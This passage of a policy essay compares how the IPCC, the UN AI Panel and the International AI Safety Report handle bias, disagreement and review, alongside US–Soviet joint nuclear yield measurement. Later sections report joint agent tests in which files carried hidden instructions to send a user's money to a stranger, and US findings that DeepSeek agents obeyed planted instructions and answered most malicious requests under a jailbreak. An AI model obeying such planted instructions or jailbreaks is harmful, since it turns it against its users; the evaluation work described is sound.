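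Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, extended the argument in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013). They compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had underpredicted at least some major effects of warming, including sea-level rise. They attributed this to a tendency to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and expect to lose more credibility by raising a false alarm than by missing a real danger.

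The pattern is plausible, but a few climate cases can't establish a general law about expert panels. There is some sign of it in AI, where the UN AI Panel notes that systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had expected. But those experts misjudged capability, and capable systems are not necessarily dangerous.

Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, described the preliminary report at its launch as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. But the same process would also remove contested claims that are reassuring, such as a prediction that companies will keep their agents under control. The report understates the danger only if most of what the members left out was alarming,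 and the Panel has not said what they left out.

The opposite charge is that a panel of like-minded experts will exaggerate. When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up further in that direction. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed this in Colorado, where about 60 people met in small groups to discuss subjects including a climate treaty. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, even when members gave their views privately afterwards.

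*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. The UN AI Panel's first brief covers both, using the attack on Hugging Face to examine the loss of human control. In July the Panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for its briefs. The attack was a good reason to take up another subject first, but a body that always writes about the latest incident will give governments a distorted picture of which risks are most common.

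Tucker and colleagues criticise the brief mainly over corporate responsibility, but they also accuse the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of relying on a contested story about catastrophe. They object that the Panel presents a position as neutral when its effect is to justify concern. The Panel is fairly careful about this in the brief but less so in the press release, where it states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without indicating how many members think so or how sure they are.

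Neither bias is inevitable. The Colorado groups started with similar views and didn't have to agree on a text. The UN AI Panel includes computer scientists, economists, doctors and a philosopher, and has to find wording that most of them accept. Its members may well moderate each other's views on most subjects. But if those who know most about AI agents share a view of the danger, their colleagues may defer to them on that subject. The public can't tell which happened, because the Panel doesn't publish members' views before and after discussion.

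The IPCC has since found a better way to report alarming possibilities that experts cannot agree on. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It gave this outcome low confidence and explained that the uncertainty came from the ice sheets. Readers can see that most of the evidence points to a smaller rise, and why scientists can't exclude the larger one.

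### Disagreement in the AI reports

The UN AI Panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, but says little about its own disagreements. It calls the preliminary report "a broad consensus among its members" and says that members need not endorse every point, so readers can't assume that all 40 accept any given one. This contradicts Ressa, who called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on".

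The preliminary report doesn't use a calibrated scale or include dissents. Where experts outside the Panel disagree, it often notes only the disagreement. In a passage on elections, for example, the Panel writes that some experts see recent cases as AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It doesn't name either group, compare their sizes or explain what evidence would settle the matter.

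The Panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- productivity and the wider economy
- jobs
- chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- how well governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

This list is the most useful record of doubt in the report because researchers and funders can act on it. It omits loss of control, although the Panel presents the items only as examples.

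In the September brief, the Panel wrote that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction "plausible", while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely". These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could accept both. The two groups may disagree about the probability, with one putting it at 2% and the other at 40%, or they may agree on 2% but disagree about how much that should worry governments. If each group gave a probability, readers could tell which.

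The *International AI Safety Report*, in its first full edition in January 2025, sorted expert opinion into more groups than the Panel did. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. They disagreed about the next few years: some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The Panel's two-way split leaves out this last group, whose position matters most to a government deciding how much to spend on a risk that will probably not occur. But "modest" is no clearer than "plausible", and the report didn't say how many experts held each view.

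For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs structured debates between people who disagree about AI risk. Even so, they say that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly everything that could happen. In a discussion of the report recorded in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio urged policymakers to prepare for all plausible scenarios. Governments cannot prepare equally for all of them, so they need at least a rough idea of which are more probable.

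The 2026 edition describes no scale of confidence or likelihood in its account of its scope and methods, and it has no annex for dissenting views. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any individual writer or adviser, though the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. This protects contributors who disagree with a passage, but readers can't tell which passages those are.

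Older bodies have more demanding rules for reporting disagreement. The IPCC's procedures require authors to represent differing scientific views in the report where appropriate. When IARC's experts interpret the evidence in significantly different ways, they summarise each interpretation, give the reasons for it and indicate how much support it had.

Printing dissents lets a company or government that dislikes a finding quote the one expert who rejected it and leave out the 39 who did not. IARC's practice reduces this problem by showing the balance of support. Members of the UN AI Panel would also need to sign their dissents, so that readers could see when an objection to a finding about a company's models came from one of that company's employees.

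The Panel could adopt these practices for its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations expects in 2027. Bengio's statement in the July press release shows why they are needed. He said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, which would be true whether the chance of such harm were one in two or one in a million.

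## Expert review and government approval of the text

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI decide for themselves when a report is ready. IPCC authors first have to answer thousands of outside comments, and then governments go through each report's summary sentence by sentence. This process takes years and has removed important findings from some summaries, but it also makes the result harder for governments to disown.

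### From first draft to approved summary

Governments agree on an IPCC report's outline, schedule and budget before anyone starts writing. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), the text then goes through four stages:

1. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. The authors revise it, and governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least eight weeks. They also see an early version of the summary for policymakers.
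3. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send another round of written comments on the summary.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments properly. These editors cannot have written or reviewed the same material. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

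Answering review comments takes a lot of work. In *A philosopher at the IPCC* (2014), John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and a lead author of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, recalls answering about 600 of the 38,000 comments his working group received. Across a whole assessment, 782 authors handled almost 200,000 comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*.

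Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the much longer chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed the wording. An IPCC fact sheet (2018) explains that authors may then make only minor corrections to the chapters and changes that keep them consistent with the summary, which they must list in writing. Adjusting a chapter to fit its summary does little harm, though it seems odd, as long as authors refuse any summary wording that the chapters don't support.

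According to Broome, the draft appears on a screen, delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors say whether the underlying report supports them. A sentence enters the summary only if the authors find that the report supports it and no delegation blocks it, so a single government can keep out a well-supported claim.

### What approval does to a summary

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts of eight summaries, from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments, with the approved versions. All eight approved versions were longer, by 17% to 53%. Most of the sensitive passages examined also grew, and the large cuts came where delegates failed to agree.

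| Passage | Words in draft | Words in approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent pause in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon emissions and climate targets (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change in the impacts summary (2014) | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the same subject in the synthesis summary (2014) | 156 | 0 |

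The passage on total emissions shows that a finding can survive strong opposition. It introduced the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide people can ever emit if warming is to stay below a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and delegates reportedly approved the passage last. *Changing climate change*, a history of the idea, reports that the chapter's authors had expected resistance and prepared the supporting text with particular care.

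Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The authors made 598 of them before the meeting, after reading governments' written comments. These changes were mainly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the meeting more often added examples, highlighted policy relevance or shifted the emphasis. Much of the benefit of government review therefore seems to come from written comments, which authors can reject.

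Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and the researchers classified the changes partly from their own knowledge of why people had made them. An outsider might have thought a government was softening a finding when the researchers recorded the change as improving the balance. They also credit the way chairs run these meetings with helping sensitive material survive, and cite the box that Field's group kept as their example.

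### The cuts to the 2014 mitigation summary

Governments made the most disputed cuts in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary on ways to limit climate change. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, had risen sharply over the previous decade.

According to Broome, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting these figures. Other countries objected strongly, but keeping the figures required consensus. The authors then asked to include a reference to the figures in the full report, and Saudi Arabia opposed that as well. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection and listing the deleted figures, but this also failed. By the end of an all-night session, the summary contained no reference to any part of the report that mentioned income groups. Broome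 says the figures contained no scientific error and calls their removal political censorship.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, co-led the chapter on international cooperation. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes a small group of delegates and authors who had two hours, starting at 11 pm, to agree on a section about international cooperation. They removed almost 75% of the text. (Mach and colleagues put the cut at 66%, but they started from an earlier draft and compared only matching paragraphs.) Several of the delegates, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks. They were asked to approve a critical assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated. Stavins calls this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

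The working group's three co-chairs answered him in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They said that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the cuts had not affected the chapters or the longer technical summary. Both points are true, and Stavins and Broome accept the second. But the authors' agreement shows only that the remaining sentences were accurate, not that the summary gave a fair picture of the report, and few ministers will search 2,000 pages of chapters for what the summary leaves out.

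Three other IPCC authors, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, partly sided with the governments. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), they argued that complaints of government overreach were too simple and that shielding the process from governments would probably make the reports less relevant to policy. How countries are grouped does have political consequences. During negotiations for the Paris Agreement, a chart of soaring emissions in middle-income countries could support demands that they do more, while a chart of emissions per person or total emissions since 1850 would put more pressure on rich countries. Printing several charts would have addressed this objection without hiding anything.

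### How far approval commits governments

The main defence of line-by-line approval is that it gives governments a stake in the findings. De Pryck and Hulme write in *Governmental Approval* (2022) that approval makes member states active participants in the assessment. A government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary as the work of foreign activists, and negotiators can quote it without reopening the argument about the science.

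Government approval is useful because it seems to make a report's findings harder to dispute, but it doesn't oblige governments to act on the report or even to welcome it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at UN climate talks in Katowice, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

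### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This was badly wrong, because many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and would last far longer at the measured rates of melting. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article.

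During review of the passage, one expert pointed to evidence that some large glaciers in the region were growing, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors replied to both comments and kept the date. The claim was in a chapter on Asia, while most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were working on a separate report on physical science. The claim did not appear in the summary for policymakers, so government delegates never examined it line by line.

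The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after publication. By then it was also dealing with "Climategate", a scandal over climate scientists' private emails. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, the two episodes led the IPCC to change its procedures.

According to Hicks and Ward's account of how the IPCC writes its reports, the IPCC itself asked the InterAcademy Council to review its methods. In its August 2010 report, the Council called for review editors to use their authority to make authors consider every comment properly, and for clearer rules on sources and conflicts of interest.

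The IPCC (2011) revised its review procedures at a meeting in Kampala. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for investigating and correcting errors. Authors must now fully justify any use of unpublished material, and working groups should check passages that overlap with one another's subjects.

The last rule would probably have helped most, because a glacier specialist would have recognised the date as absurd. The other changes depend on authors following them, and the glacier passage had already broken the existing rules on checking sources. Publishing the comments and replies lets outsiders find such failures, though in this case it took them years.

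### The dispute over the timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments also agree on the schedule by consensus, so a few of them can delay a report without disputing its content. Governments have been arguing since January 2024 about when to publish the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment. They disagree about whether all three must be ready for the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a formal review of the world's progress on climate change that ends at a summit in late 2028.

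Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and allow more people to take part.

These concerns are reasonable, since a government with few climate specialists would struggle to comment on three long reports in quick succession. But the least developed countries and small islands have some of the smallest administrations, and they favour the faster schedule. A stocktake without the latest report on cutting emissions might also suit oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia.

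A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that delegates had reached by then.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
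| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase, which is the experts' part of the review, ends in June 2028. Even the fastest options would deliver two of the three reports after that, though in time for the politicians at the summit.

The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments resumed the talks online and agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December, but put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Le Figaro that the IPCC's cheerful statement about the outcome was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue under very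 difficult conditions.

IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted more time have already got it without persuading the others. In *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Varadhan (2026) reported that governments might have to plan their next steps without a consensus on questions such as whether some global warming can be reversed.

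### How the AI bodies review their reports

The UN AI Panel has avoided these problems by giving governments no role in its text. It also works much faster. Tony Oweke, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts its annual reports with IPCC cycles of six to seven years. At the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, co-chair Maria Ressa said members had written it in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. The IPCC's two main rounds of review alone take at least 14 weeks, more than twice that long.

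The preliminary report doesn't describe any outside review. An outside economist might well have noticed that it describes the productivity forecast in two conflicting ways. Oweke adds that the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the Panel released its September brief unedited.

Governments have also not committed themselves to the findings, so a state that dislikes one can say it never agreed to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

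Line-by-line approval, though, might leave much less in the text for governments to agree to. Under IPCC rules, the United States or China could have blocked the Panel's figures on their shares of AI computing power, as Saudi Arabia blocked the figures on income groups. The United States voted against appointing the Panel, so it might have blocked much more than those figures.

The *International AI Safety Report* has more outside review than the Panel but no government approval. More than 30 people write it, under Yoshua Bengio as Chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Bengio and colleagues explain that subject experts comment on early drafts and that a complete draft then goes to three groups:

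- the advisory panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate
- senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan
- reviewers from companies and civil society

The writers use the comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has the final say. A government's nominee can point out a mistake or argue for a change but can't block a sentence.

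Reviewers for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct errors about their own systems that few outsiders would notice, but they also have an interest in how the report describes the dangers of those systems. Some of the civil society reviewers, including the Alan Turing Institute and SaferAI, employ people who helped to write the report. The IPCC limits both problems by publishing all comments and replies and by appointing review editors who had no part in writing the text. The *International AI Safety Report* describes neither safeguard in its account of the process, so readers can't tell what changes a company requested or whether they were made.

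| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between reports | Six to seven years per cycle | One year | About one year |
| Outside review | Experts and governments, in several rounds | None described | Experts, government nominees, companies and civil society |
| Final decision on the summary | Governments, with the authors' agreement | Panel members | The Chair |

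### How quickly AI findings go out of date

The Panel's figures ran only to May 2026, which Ressa said at the launch on 1 July already felt like a while ago. One of its examples of rapid progress was the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the leading systems scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Later in July, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. A minister who read the report at the end of July would already have had an outdated idea of what the best systems could do.

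A report on AI has to be produced much faster than one on the climate, as the Panel's figures on AI agents show. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, a report's figure for that length will be too low by a factor of three to eight after one year. After six years, it would be too low by a factor of more than a thousand, even at the slower rate.

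Annual reports are therefore too slow for some purposes. Bengio's team published two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Panel can use its thematic briefs in the same way. Short updates work well for new test scores because readers can usually trace a score to a single source and a later update can easily correct it.

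Other findings change more slowly and are harder to check, such as how AI affects employment or why present training methods might produce agents that break their instructions. Waiting two months for outside comments on these would do little harm. The Panel could send its next annual report to governments and outside experts for a single eight-week review, then publish their comments with its replies. It would need a complete draft by about February to have the report ready for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The review would still not commit governments to the findings, but they would have to put their objections in writing, and the Panel could reject any that the evidence didn't support.

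## Joint measurement by rival states

Rival states that dispute a measurable quantity can measure it together, instead of only arguing about someone else's measurements when they comment on a draft report. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, after the US government had spent years accusing the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed.

### How a legal test could look illegal

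The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it, although the US Senate had not ratified it. Seismometers around the world easily detect an explosion of that size, but its yield is harder to establish. Seismologists work out a magnitude, m, from the size of the seismic waves and then find the yield, Y, in kilotons from

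m = a + b log Y,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and the constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield.

The constants depend on the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock deep beneath the US site in Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives constants of 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk.

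In the 1970s, US analysts had no Soviet explosions of known yield from which to work out the second pair, so they used a formula based mainly on Nevada tests. From 1977, they first subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitudes. According to Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987), the government set this correction at 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat", although evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.4. Evernden and Marsh themselves estimated it at about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

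The choice greatly changes the result. The government kept its own constants secret, but the published ones show the effect for a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1.

| Method | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| Nevada constants, no correction | 491 |
| Nevada constants, correction of 0.2 | 278 |
| Nevada constants, correction of 0.45 | 137 |
| Semipalatinsk constants | 158 |

With the official correction, a test close to the limit would have looked like a flagrant violation. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the Air Force's scientific reviewers chose a low correction to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Such caution is reasonable in military planning, but the resulting estimates are poor evidence for an accusation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

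Evernden and Marsh checked the yields separately using waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which are little affected by the rock beneath a test site. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that small errors in the formula could explain the excess, and the two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The data gave little support to the charge of cheating, though they could not prove that every Soviet test was legal.

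US officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. Seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40, and it was just as likely to measure 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not know whether the estimate would be too low or too high.

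The treaty already required both sides to exchange the yields of past tests at each site once they ratified it. Seismologists could then use those yields to calculate the right constants. But some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and their reluctance held back the data that would have reduced those doubts.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

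In 1987, specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats break this deadlock. The two sides decided to test their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, and their governments signed an agreement in May 1988. Seven Soviet scientists were already living at the Nevada site to prepare when the United States exploded a weapon of its own there, the Associated Press reported in *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site*.

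The Americans set off the first joint test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set off the second at Semipalatinsk in September. Both sides took measurements at both sites. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The US government expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and considered it much better than seismology.

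In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated the American test's yield at 140 kilotons, using the distant measurements that US officials had dismissed as unreliable. The chief US negotiator insisted that the test was clearly legal, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' own device had registered a US "violation".

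The readings did not conflict, because CORRTEX could measure a 140-kiloton test as anything up to 182 kilotons. But the Americans now needed the same allowance for error that they had refused the Soviet Union.

The joint test at Semipalatinsk also gave seismologists a yield measured by both sides for an explosion there, and the Soviet Union handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Seismologists needed yields from several explosions because the rock varies even within the site. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) reports a difference of about 0.15 in magnitude between two parts of the main testing area, enough to change a yield estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

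Van der Vink and Paine report that the US government refused to publish the Soviet data, although the Soviet Union had agreed to their release. Outsiders got some figures in 1989, when a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past tests. Seismologists could compare the yields of four of these tests with signals recorded in Norway. The results matched to within 30%, the accuracy the US government had claimed for CORRTEX. In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new procedures for verification.

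The James Martin Center attributes the joint measurement to the thaw in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part, thought the most important result was that people on both sides came to trust each other.

Van der Vink and Paine are more skeptical. CORRTEX works only if the testing country announces an explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it can't catch secret tests under a complete ban. In their account, US officials who opposed such a ban liked this limitation, because arguing about CORRTEX used up time. A Soviet official told Paine that Moscow went along to avoid offending Washington while the two were negotiating cuts in other weapons. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around Semipalatinsk.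 But a former Pentagon official had given a similar account of the American motive in 1988.

If this account is right, each government needed its own reason to let in the other's instruments, but the two did not need a common goal.

### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint tests of AI models, none of which included China. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a trial on a single model before the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls this trial a "proof-of-concept". The United States is not among the countries named as taking part in the second and third tests.

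Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, published in February 2025, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, and whether an AI model can grade the answers as well as a person.

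The same nine members then tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led tests on hacking. For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes adapted 79 tasks on each topic from public collections and from a new set written in Kenya. They translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two unnamed models acted as agents, a larger closed one ("Model A") and a smaller one with downloadable weights ("Model B"). Two other models graded them, and human annotators then checked the grades.

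An agent that received a plainly harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, passed only if it refused outright. Other tasks were harmless but contained a trap. For example, a file the agent had to read might include a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it obeyed even partly or refused the whole task.

The agents did badly. AISI, the British institute, reports a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly above the average for other languages. In their best languages, Model A passed about 57% of tasks and Model B about 35%. In the earlier exercise, where models only had to chat, the highest pass rate was about 99%.

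The institutes themselves warn against a direct comparison, because the models, topics and amount of data all changed between the exercises. Other features of the test also affect the scores:

- On some tasks, an agent failed if it could not operate its tools, so the test counted incompetence as unsafe behaviour. This may have lowered the score of the smaller model.
- Model B's developer offers support for only three of the nine languages.
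- With 158 tasks, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages may be chance.
- The human annotators could see the AI graders' verdicts, which may have made the two agree more often than they would have independently.

Seah and colleagues state that the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and that the models' results were secondary. That is the right priority for a new method, and it resembles the calibration of a seismic formula. The Network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluators. The exercises show that nine governments can agree on a procedure, but these governments were not accusing each other of anything, and agreement is easier when none of them has much to lose from the result.

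### The US evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre for testing AI has meanwhile examined Chinese models by itself. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results:

- The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
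- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.
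- One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use.

The gap on jailbreaks is so wide that a fault in the method is unlikely to explain all of it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat this kind of test, but outsiders can't run the private benchmarks that the centre built with universities and other federal agencies.

Other results are weaker than they look. The cost comparison shows that a cheaper American alternative existed, not that American models are cheaper in general. The test of political narratives covered only one government's narratives. A Chinese agency could just as easily count how often American models repeat the US government's claims and publish only that.

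The US government also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI". He concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that goes far beyond what tests of one company can show. Few people in Washington would have accepted the same figures without checking if a Chinese ministry had published them with the countries reversed.

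The centre has also reported favourable findings about its rivals. In November 2025 it called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* adds that the release points to growing depth in China's AI industry. In 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from Z.ai, another Chinese company, according to NIST.

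The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US government now replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). By November 2026 the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This will make it harder to persuade Beijing that the centre's findings are purely technical.

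### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from both countries do work together on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Singapore's government organised the first edition in 2025 and in May 2026 invited scientists, companies and officials back to update it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

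The contributors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also took part, as did people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. Nobody from CAISSI is listed. All contributed as individuals, so none of them committed a government or a company to anything.

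The document is based on the idea that rivals can share some safety research without helping each other compete. Casper and Mindermann compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but exchange safety information because a crash makes people afraid to fly in any company's aircraft. Their candidates for shared work include risk evaluation methods, thresholds for unacceptable danger and some verification methods.

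The 2026 edition responds to a year of growing misuse. It keeps the earlier three areas of research (assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use) and adds a fourth, on how society can withstand AI failures and attacks. It gives more attention to models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove, and to models that undermine human oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

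The participants agreed on these priorities fairly easily, partly because a research agenda doesn't require anyone to accept an unwelcome result. The aviation comparison holds better for some topics than for others. Companies and governments gain from knowing how to stop an agent from leaking passwords. But a harder test of hacking skill helps a government find out which models would make the best weapons, and the Consensus lists such tests among its priorities.

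### Why a model is harder to measure than a bomb

The nuclear dispute was about a single number, the yield of an explosion, which the treaty limited to 150 kilotons. Every explosion had a true yield that several independent methods could estimate. The United States and China have no comparable limit on what an AI model may do, so they would first have to agree on what to measure. A model also has no single true pass rate, because the rate depends on the tasks, tools and grading rules. Two institutes that choose these differently may get 40% and 57% and both have measured correctly.

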